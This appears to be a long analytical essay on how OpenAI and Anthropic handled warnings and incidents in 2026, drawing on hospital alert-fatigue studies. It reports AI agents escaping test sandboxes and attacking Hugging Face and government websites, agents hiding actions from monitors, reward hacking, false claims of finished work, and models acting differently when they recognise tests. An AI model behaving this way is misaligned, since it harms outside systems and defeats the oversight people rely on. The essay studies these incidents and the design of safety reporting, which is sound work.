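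Several entries concern reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Developers call each task, with its tools and scoring, an environment. A model "reward hacks" when it collects the reward without doing the task as intended.

| When (2026) | Company | What came before | What the company did | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Signs of reward hacking in training | Discarded part of a training run for Claude Mythos Preview | Three days of training lost |
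| Early April | Anthropic | Its security team's judgement that exposure was growing faster than defences | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features | Most teams finished by early summer |
| April | Anthropic | Flawed environments arriving faster than staff could fix them | Froze changes to its RL environments | About a month |
| Disclosed 20 July | OpenAI | Unwanted actions by a long-running model in limited internal use | Paused internal access to the model | Not stated; limited access returned several weeks before 20 July |
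| 20 to 25 July | OpenAI | Its agents' attack on the company Hugging Face | Stopped the evaluation involved, then all work on the research model mainly responsible | No end date given |
| From July | OpenAI | The same attack | Paused RL training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | The attack, and early evidence that Astra might be Critical | Held back its largest planned RL run | Restarted 28 August |
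| 7 August | OpenAI | Tests that could not rule out Critical cyber capability | Slowed Astra and paused work that did not meet stricter security rules | Several weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Claude models' unauthorised access to real systems during tests | Paused external cyber evaluations, and briefly internal ones | Resumed by 31 August |
| August | Anthropic | The same incidents | Paused higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August |
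| 20 September | OpenAI | An agent in training got around its internet restrictions | Stopped that run for good, then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until 1 October |
| Late September | OpenAI | Internal alignment tests | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra launched on 17 November |

The last entry relies on press reports. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

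OpenAI said the September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI counted from 20 September, when it stopped only the affected run, and it decided on the wider pause later. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, six days before training resumed. OpenAI's own report gives the 20 September escape as the reason for the pause, but many readers will have attributed it to other incidents, because the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that other agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer.

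The companies do not cite a published risk report as the direct reason for any of these twelve decisions. They acted on something their own staff or monitoring had detected, or on an incident that had already reached someone else's systems. They took no action on some warnings.

### The alerts before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives the dates of several earlier signs of trouble.

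Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to the cybersecurity test and the message board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared software service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

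OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The warnings failed at different points. The team's observation in May apparently was not shared widely, since OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. The June alert reached people who could recommend a stop, but they decided against one. The company acted in July, but its repairs did not close every route out.

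None of this establishes a cry-wolf effect or alert fatigue, because OpenAI does not explain the on-call staff's reasoning or say how many alerts they were handling. They may have found the alert hard to interpret. A test of hacking ability sets off security alarms even when it is working properly, so an alarm during such a test is weak evidence that the agent has left its boundaries. The staff also had no precedent to guide them, since OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of its kind.

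OpenAI's decision in early July looks more like the near-miss bias that Dillon and Tinsley found among their NASA participants. Agents had taken control of an internal service without doing any known harm outside the company. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted within two days, when it could have concluded that its agents would keep looking for ways out and that its barriers were weaker than it had thought.

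A stop in June would have been a small loss compared with the attack and the two-week training pause that followed. Suppose it had lasted two days, like the one in July, and had been certain to prevent both. Stopping would then have been worthwhile at any probability of attack above 2/14, or about 14%, even if OpenAI had ignored the harm to Hugging Face and counted a day of testing as equal to a day of training. The July stop shows that certainty is too generous an assumption. If a stop had only an even chance of preventing the attack, the threshold would double to about 29%. The real threshold was probably lower than either figure, because losing a day of one evaluation matters far less than losing a day of training on the company's latest models.

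Outside investigators could not fill the gaps in OpenAI's account. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They examined about 1,300 agent transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. Redwood's summary of the work, published under the same title (Greenblatt, 2026), states that the agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, not the effectiveness of the safeguards or of OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but their report does not explain why a person who saw the June alert let the test continue.

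### Flags that reviewers took for false alarms

Anthropic's automated monitors flag RL environments that a model could cheat in, and a person decides what to do about each flag. Anthropic found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of these flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

Conditions at Anthropic resembled those of the overloaded clinicians. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and problems were arising faster than it could filter or fix them. But it doesn't say how many flags the reviewers wrongly dismissed, or whether the reviewers were short of time or distrusted the monitor. It plans to tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag and to make the monitors more precise, so it seems to think some of the flags were false.

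During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only once staff had fixed them. To see what environments that reward cheating would teach, the company trained a model on 80 environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had judged open to cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The version without this training and several released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that the monitors were warning about a problem that matters, but it doesn't measure the harm from the flags that reviewers dismissed, because it used a far higher concentration of bad environments than a normal training run.

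After its own missed alerts, OpenAI changed what staff should do when they are unsure whether an alert is real. Under rules it announced on 18 August, its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical boundary. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, staff should have paused the June test, which kept running after an alert that nobody fully understood. If "conclusively" means 99% sure, staff should now pause an activity when they see more than a 1% chance that the alert is real.

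The September incident was an early test of this rule. A human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later. That is five times the 30 minutes in the August rule, but far less than the 23 days between the June alert and the shutdown of the test on 20 July. The two alerts concerned different behaviour, so the rule may not explain all of the improvement.

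### Delays in telling others

A company can also be slow to pass a warning on to the people affected. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had accessed an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and told the government on 10 September. The delay was between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August the company found out.

Anthropic was slow to detect an incident, rather than to report it. The first unauthorised intrusion by its models happened in April, and the company did not detect it for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic began the review that uncovered the problem on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure.

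By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The notifications followed a broad review of past activity that the company began after the Hugging Face attack. Many of those organisations may not have known about the activity before the review.

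Legal duties may not cover these cases. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents only once they have put a model on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

### Whether companies act only after an incident

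Between February and April, Anthropic acted because its own monitoring and security staff had found problems. No outside victim had come forward, and no rival had yet disclosed an attack. Anthropic's decisions are the best evidence against a strict version of the view that companies ignore reports and act only when something goes wrong, which a quick reading of the table might suggest.

These early decisions were fairly modest, however. Anthropic gave up three days of training in February, and the April freeze stopped changes to environments but not training. The company also gave this account on 31 August, a month after admitting its models had broken into real systems, so it had an obvious reason to show that it had been careful before. Moving 150 engineers was a larger commitment, though it served the company's own security as well as the public's.

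OpenAI's slowing of Astra is a second exception. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) describes it as possibly the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI acted on tests and expert assessments. But it acted 18 days after it linked its agents to that attack, and on 18 August it cited both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for its caution. The same test results might have had less effect in June. The cause of GPT-6.1 Astra's shelving is also hard to isolate, because news of it came within days of the September pause.

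The broadest interruptions followed real incidents. An incident may remove doubt that the danger exists. It may also change the consequences the company faces, because customers, prosecutors and legislators are now watching. A company could therefore have believed its internal reports all along and still found a pause worthwhile only after an incident.

Incidents also influenced companies that hadn't suffered them. Anthropic checked its transcripts because OpenAI had disclosed an escape. An admission of failure is more believable than most warnings between rivals because it embarrasses the company making it. Anthropic could also search its own records for the same problem instead of relying on OpenAI's word.

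Outside reports have led AI companies to make repairs, but not to pause. On 22 October METR and Redwood published the results of a pilot review from earlier in 2026, which had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, though The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood had not verified this. The weaknesses were specific, and OpenAI could fix them without giving up a product. Responding to a finding that the company's overall risk was too high would have required much more.

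### Whether earlier reports prepared the later action

Reports may matter even when an incident is what finally prompts a company to act. OpenAI had defined Critical cyber capability years before Astra, so when the test results came back, it didn't have to create a category or argue from scratch about what it required. Anthropic already had tools for detecting reward hacking. It had been building them since an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, began reward hacking and no one noticed until late in training.

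METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had also documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies before the summer. The Decoder reported that after the attack, METR drew on these cases to argue that companies should log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. OpenAI gave METR access within weeks. OpenAI and the other three companies in the report had already worked with METR, which may have made that access easier to arrange.

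Earlier reports did not prevent the incidents, which is evidence against this reading. Anthropic says its models explained away signs that they were connected to the real internet and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier system cards. Yet it still relied largely on a single layer of defence in its evaluations, and for most of them it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

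In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic says its pre-release auditing did not warn it that misalignment this severe was present. The fault was therefore at least partly in severity calibration. The system cards named the right problems but understated their severity, so a company that believed its own reports would have seen little reason to rebuild its defences. A reader tired of warnings could behave the same way, but that is not the explanation Anthropic gives. OpenAI's existing evaluations also failed to capture the problems its long-running model showed in internal use.

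Incidents also led companies to create new tests. OpenAI turned the long-running model's failures into new evaluations before restoring access. After the Hugging Face attack, it built a test that gives a model an opportunity to attack surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Anthropic added tests based on its own incidents. A report written in October could therefore warn of dangers that one from May would have missed. An incident may also have given companies the evidence they needed to act on a test the following month.

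New tests do not guarantee that the fixes are sufficient. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research environments in August, but an agent still got out on 20 September. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used teams of agents to attack its defences during the pause that followed. The agents found previously unknown flaws and further routes to the internet. OpenAI patched these before restarting, and told the Associated Press in September that it expected to "hit pause" again.

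### The warnings nobody hears about

We can't tell from these cases how often companies ignore warnings, because outsiders learn about a neglected alert mainly when something later goes wrong. Suppose staff dismiss 100 alerts in a year, 99 of them correctly, and an attack follows the other one. Investigators will find one dismissed warning followed by harm, and the company will look negligent. The public would see the same thing if staff had wrongly dismissed 50 of the 100 alerts but harm had followed only one.

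Voluntary disclosure has the opposite bias. A company can announce a pause and present it as responsible behaviour, but it gains little by publishing a rejected memo that recommended one. Some employees do speak out, such as Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned publicly on 8 September and accused the company of being irresponsible with its models and careless about their danger. IT Brew's *AI threats and risk are changing how we see the technology* reports this general accusation but doesn't describe a particular warning that managers rejected, so it reveals little about how Anthropic treats internal reports.

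The twelve decisions also come from only two companies, and several share a cause. All were made within eight months, while models were becoming much better at hacking. No similar company received the same reports without an incident, or had the same incident without earlier reports. Without such a comparison, the order of events can suggest why a company acted but can't show what it would have done without the reports or the incident.

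### How outsiders responded

Legislators and prosecutors reacted strongly to the incidents. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu, reported that by 10 August US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. Years of warnings had evidently not stopped these officials from responding, but they were responding to attacks that had already happened, so their reaction is weak evidence of how they would treat another forecast.

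Representative Casar's letter is better evidence of how a legislator reads a company's reports. In it, he cites Anthropic's August post, compares dates and complains that nothing in the company's answer suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Casar or his staff read the material closely and treated a reassuring account with more suspicion than an alarming one.

Journalists seem to have been more selective. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that most coverage of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* led with the change in its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". The article argues that the most serious disclosure was the eleven-month gap in the filters against biological weapons, which was detailed in Section 4 of the long report. Overload could explain why the rating change drew more attention, but so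 could news editors' usual preference for a simple change.

Other readers openly discount the gravest warnings. Ram Bala, a professor at Santa Clara University who studies the AI industry, told IT Brew that the extinction-level risks cited by Coxon and others are overblown. President Trump also thinks AI fears are overblown, according to Condon, and said that people calling for a slowdown "want to stop our progress" because the United States is ahead of China. Neither man says in these remarks that he has heard too many warnings. A few quotations can't show how common these attitudes are, and people may not recognise fatigue in themselves. Testing for fatigue would require a survey that gives the same new warning to officials who had seen many earlier ones and officials who had seen few.

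Some expert readers have lost trust in company reports because the companies missed dangers, not because they raised false alarms as in the fable. Alan Chan, a research fellow at GovAI, told reporters in September that "we can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models". *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reported that he thought the tests companies publish before a release might not represent how they use their models internally, sometimes with safeguards switched off. Casar was also reacting to missed dangers. In the tornado research, both missed storms and false alarms reduced trust, and AI companies had several well-documented misses in 2026.

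## How the design of a report changes the response

Outside reports have led AI companies to fix specific faults but not to pause. Assessors may therefore have some influence on the response through how they present their findings. Most of the evidence on this comes from hospitals, where designers have changed the form of alerts and checked what clinicians did next.

### Severity grades

Grading warnings by severity should help a busy reader find the serious ones first. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same drug-interaction checking service. Only one displayed alerts differently according to severity. Clinicians there complied with 29% of alerts, against 10% at the other centre. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%.

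The 100% figure is weak evidence of persuasion, because the most severe alerts at that centre were "hard stops", which do not let the clinician go ahead. The result for moderately severe alerts (29% against 10%) is better evidence, but the two centres may have differed in other ways. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes a study of electronic prescribing in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than milder ones.

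A hospital can also drop the lower grades of alert altogether, as Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center did in January 2014 when it stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity. According to *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019), the share of medication orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and acceptance rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. Among orders with a single alert, clinicians accepted 398 of 19,217 interaction alerts (2.1%) before the change and 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) afterwards.

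This may not mean that clinicians were paying more attention. If there were as many severe alerts before the change, and clinicians accepted 3.9% of them then too, they would have accepted about 1.5% of the intermediate alerts. Removing those would have raised the average without anyone behaving differently. Clinicians also acted on fewer interaction alerts in total. Acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%, so fewer interruptions did not make clinicians respond more to the other warnings.

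Grades also need a shared meaning. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no consensus on how many severity levels to use or what to call them. One expert on its panel thought that an interaction should count as more severe when the doctor has an easy alternative. This mixes how serious a danger is with how easy it is to avoid, so an AI company that graded this way could call a minor danger severe because it was easy to fix.

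Assessors can express uncertainty by spreading a grade over several levels. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, each with a detailed description. An expert who thought a danger would probably be minor but might be catastrophic could give 90 points to "minor" and 10 to "catastrophic" instead of choosing a single label.

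### Who receives the warning

Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles on the design of drug alerts. The most common changes were grading alerts by risk, adding shortcuts for common corrections and requiring clinicians to give a reason for dismissing a warning. None of these appeared to make prescribers accept the advice more often. Only tailoring alerts to the recipient's role appeared to increase acceptance, for example when a pharmacist received the alert and then advised the prescriber.

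In the 22 studies that checked patients' charts for a changed prescription, prescribers accepted an average of 39% of the advice in pop-ups that interrupted them and 62% of the advice delivered in other ways. The evidence for tailoring alerts to the recipient's role is weaker. Only four of these systems sent alerts to pharmacists, and the reviewers judged their advantage by looking at a plot. Some of the four dealt with kidney function, where Poly and colleagues' review suggests that alerts are often right, so the content of the alerts may explain part of their success.

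Hussain and colleagues suggest that pharmacists give advice politely, that prescribers already consult them on such questions, and that pharmacists filter out irrelevant alerts. Grading alerts does none of these things. If seven of ten alerts do not apply to a patient, a doctor who receives all ten in different colours still has to find the three that do. The review is therefore a reason not to rely on grading alone, though grades could help a pharmacist decide which alerts to pass on.

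A safety specialist at an AI company could fill the pharmacist's role by taking each finding to the executive who can act on it. Such a specialist might have told OpenAI's incident-response leaders about the agents' message board before the Hugging Face attack. The specialist could also stop warnings from getting through, so the company should record which findings the specialist held back and why.

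The choice of recipient also affects what people are willing to report. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine American industries. They identify seven design choices:

- whether the aim is learning or accountability
- who submits and who receives reports
- whether the system covers safety, security or rights
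- how close to harm an event must come before it counts
- whether reporting is voluntary
- who learns the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does next

Wei and Heim argue that one system can rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer their mistakes. In aviation, the regulator handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and can guarantee anonymity. An AI engineer could similarly report an agent's harmless escape to a body with no power to punish, while the company reported actual attacks to a regulator. Wei and Heim rely on case studies, which can show how other industries arrange reporting but not whether recipients would act on AI reports.

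### A recommended action

Trinkley, Kroehl and colleagues (2021), in *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices*, tested a redesigned alert against the software vendor's standard one in a randomised trial at 28 primary care clinics. Both alerts were for patients with heart failure who were not taking a recommended type of beta-blocker, a heart drug. Half of the clinics got the standard alert, which sent clinicians to a separate ordering screen. The other half got the redesigned alert, which let clinicians prepare the prescription immediately. It also displayed the patient's recent blood pressure and heart rate, included advice on when to be cautious and linked to supporting evidence.

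The redesigned alert led to a new prescription 14% of the time (15 of 106 alerts), and the standard one never did (0 of 59). The researchers also counted an alert as "adopted" if the clinician did anything other than dismiss it outright, and by that measure clinicians adopted 62% of the redesigned alerts and 29% of the standard ones. However, the redesigned alert had no dismiss button, which may account for some of the difference. The researchers changed all the features together, so the trial cannot show how much the recommended action contributed.

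Accepting the redesigned alert was the easiest way to close it, and two clinicians ordered the drug by accident. The researchers excluded these orders from the 14%, and neither patient collected the drug. Executives could make a similar mistake if a report let them close the matter by choosing a convenient response, such as adding another filter, without considering whether it would work.

A promise to act also needs checking. Hussain and colleagues cite a study of clinicians who overrode alerts by saying they would monitor the patient. Researchers found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of these cases. If a company answers a finding by promising to monitor it, the report should state what the company will measure, and the next report should give the result.

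### Evidence the reader can check

Clinicians interviewed for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* wanted short recommendations with links to the evidence. These links let readers who doubt the source check the claim. Mozilla's developers could likewise check each reported flaw by running a test case. The model of warnings between rival laboratories also supports using evidence that the recipient can verify with little help.

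Outsiders can rarely check published AI test results. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 results from 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the distinct measurements lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported results. A score with a missing setting may still be correct, but readers have to take it on trust.

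The proposed cards collect what is known about each result and flag whether someone could repeat it, how complete the documentation is, who produced it, and whether it is comparable with other scores. Researchers and policy readers see different views of the same record. A policy adviser could then notice that a reassuring score came only from the developer without reading the technical paper.

### Probabilities and confidence

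Students in LeClerc and Joslyn's study made better decisions when their advice came with a probability, but a probability does not show how much evidence supports it. Suppose one model misbehaves in 1 of 20 tests and another in 50 of 1,000. Both rates are 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25% for the first model and from about 4% to 7% for the second. A company might reasonably run more tests on the first model and start repairing the second.

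*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reports some consensus among risk researchers that a probability should come with a judgement of how strong the knowledge behind it is. It finds that proposed summary cards for AI systems give the likelihood and severity of harm but little information about the uncertainty in either.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines the same gap in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. A safety case usually ends in a yes-or-no claim, for example that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Executives then have to ask how confident they should be in that claim.

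Barrett and colleagues analyzed a fragment of a case with seven parts, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a company would need 99.3% confidence in each part, because 0.993^7 is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each part, it could be only about 70% confident in the conclusion. This assumes that the parts are independent, and a company could be more confident if several separate arguments supported the same claim. Barrett and colleagues suggest showing confidence to executives visually where possible. They also propose using language models instead of experts to estimate the probabilities, which would make the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily well calibrated.

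### Changes since the last report, and findings of low risk

Putting changes first should help directors find what is new in a familiar report. But a change in a score is informative only if the test stayed the same. Reuel and colleagues grouped scores that several organisations had published for the same measurement, and in about half of the groups the scores diverged by more than the study's 5% threshold. An assessor who changes a test should therefore also run the old model on the new test before calling the difference a trend.

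Reporting that some risks are low shows readers that the assessor can distinguish between cases, and lets them focus on the other risks. Cheap tests can supply some of these findings. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies the EU legal principle that a required test must be informative enough, the least burdensome way to get the same information, and not excessive for what it reveals. The paper recommends starting with easy tests and moving to realistic, expensive ones only if the results are unclear or worrying.

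One example is a cybersecurity test that points the model to the section of code containing a flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed against real software, but a model that passes may still be harmless. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, and that 95% of dangerous models and 50% of harmless ones pass. A pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous only to 17%, while a failure lowers it to about 1%. A failure is much less reassuring if the model may have recognised the test and held back.

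Mougan and colleagues want their method to reduce the burden on developers rather than readers, but it would also produce more varied findings. None of the hospital trials tested whether an explicit all-clear makes people respond more to the remaining warnings.

### Formats tested on readers

Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, gave 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public either a short card or a full report about an AI system. Each participant then wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. People with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. This is good evidence that a shorter format helps people explain a decision, but the participants did not have to delay a product or spend money. Bogucka and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which readers found a short card easier to understand but trusted the AI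 system slightly less.

*RiskRAG* (2025) tested a more detailed AI risk report. Between 58% and 70% of readers preferred it to the alternative, depending on their profession. Developers and media professionals became less confident in their decisions after reading either report, and their confidence fell further after the more detailed one. They may have learned how much they did not know, which is useful, but less confident readers may also put off acting.

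The other AI proposals are based on less evidence about readers. Reuel and colleagues interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff, but interviews can show only what people want from a report, not what they will do with it. The proposals on confidence, proportionality and incident reporting are based on worked examples, legal reasoning and practice in other industries.

### Thresholds that bind in advance

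A company can also decide what a finding will trigger before anyone knows whose product it will delay. Hard stops in hospitals do this, but they also remove the discretion to make exceptions. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* describes an alert that made it nearly impossible for doctors to order a particular blood thinner and antibiotic together. The alert delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

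Anthropic's pledge to pause was the closest any AI company came to a hard stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, required stronger safeguards at each level of capability and committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with a promise of regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap that sets out the company's safety goals. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

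Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace of development and the world could become less safe. It also said that tests often could not show conclusively whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards.

The first argument is about how much harm a pause would prevent. The less harm it would prevent, the higher the action threshold, as with a safeguard that stops only some attacks. If a pause would prevent only a tenth of the loss because rivals would build an equally dangerous model anyway, a threshold of 1% rises to 10%.

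Critics can reply that Anthropic now judges both the danger and the size of its lead itself, which raises GovAI's concern about self-reporting. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* he was concerned that, without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. A pledge to pause might also persuade rivals to make one, and a pause would then prevent more harm than Anthropic assumes.

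Fixed thresholds give assessors a reason not to make a finding that would automatically stop a launch. Removing that consequence may have made Anthropic's reports more candid, and the company raised its misalignment rating six months later. But the higher rating did not oblige it to pause, and one change of rating is not enough to show whether candour improved.

A company could reduce the pressure on assessors by tying a finding to a smaller step, such as an outside review or a pause in one activity. For example, OpenAI's rule says staff should pause an activity if they cannot dismiss an alert within 30 minutes. This leaves the decision about the whole product open, but someone has to look into the problem before work continues.

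### Rewriting a report with ten alarms

Suppose a company's report on a new coding agent lists ten findings and calls each one "a serious risk requiring urgent attention". The table ranks the findings by expected loss, which is the chance of harm before the next report, due in six months, multiplied by the loss if the harm occurs. The figures are invented.

| Finding | Chance | Loss | Expected loss | Confidence | What would change the verdict |
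|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents can leave the test environment | 20% | $200m | $40m | Medium | An outside team fails to get out in 50 attempts |
| 2. The model could help someone make a pathogen | 0.5% | $6bn | $30m | Low | A laboratory trial with novices |
| 3. The monitor misses hidden actions | 10% | $100m | $10m | Medium | It catches 95% of planted cases |
| 4. Thieves could copy the model | 2% | $400m | $8m | Medium | An outside security test |
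| 5. Web pages can trick the model into leaking data | 30% | $10m | $3m | High | Leaks become rare in repeated attacks |
| 6. The model cheats on coding tasks | 50% | $2m | $1m | High | Customers start using its code without review |
| 7. The model claims to have finished work it has not done | 40% | $1m | $0.4m | High | The same fault appears in safety work |
| 8. The model ranks job applicants unfairly | 5% | $5m | $0.25m | Low | An audit of real applications |
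| 9. Heavy use causes outages | 10% | $1m | $0.1m | High | A hospital comes to depend on the service |
| 10. The model sometimes recognises a test | 1% | $5m | $0.05m | Low | It behaves worse when it does not recognise one |

The first two findings account for about three-quarters of the total expected loss, and the report could describe the last four as low risks. The full entry for the first finding would give the escape rate, which was 9 of 10 trials, up from 2 of 10 in the last report on the same test. It would also include the logs, a request that the head of infrastructure close the environment until engineers have repaired it, and a one-week deadline for a reply. If all 50 of an outside team's escape attempts then failed, an escape rate above about 6% would be unlikely, and the finding could move down the list.

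The rewrite could hide connections between the findings. An agent that escapes is more dangerous if the monitor also misses what it does, but the table lists these faults separately. The tenth finding has the smallest expected loss, and an executive who reads only the first three rows would miss it. But if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, as that finding suggests, several of the other estimates may be too low.

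Ranking by money can also hide who suffers. The $5 million for unfair ranking might include the company's legal costs but not the applicants' lost jobs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges a similar difficulty in comparing deaths with damage to democratic institutions, and putting a dollar figure on the harm does not remove it.

An author can also use the ranking to play down an unwelcome finding without deleting it. Changing the chance in the second row from 0.5% to 0.05% would cut the expected loss to $3 million and move the pathogen finding from second place to joint fourth. With so little evidence, the lower figure would be hard to disprove. If the evidence allowed anything from 0.05% to 5%, the report should give that range and the resulting expected loss, $3 million to $300 million. Readers could then see that the finding might belong at the top of the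 list.
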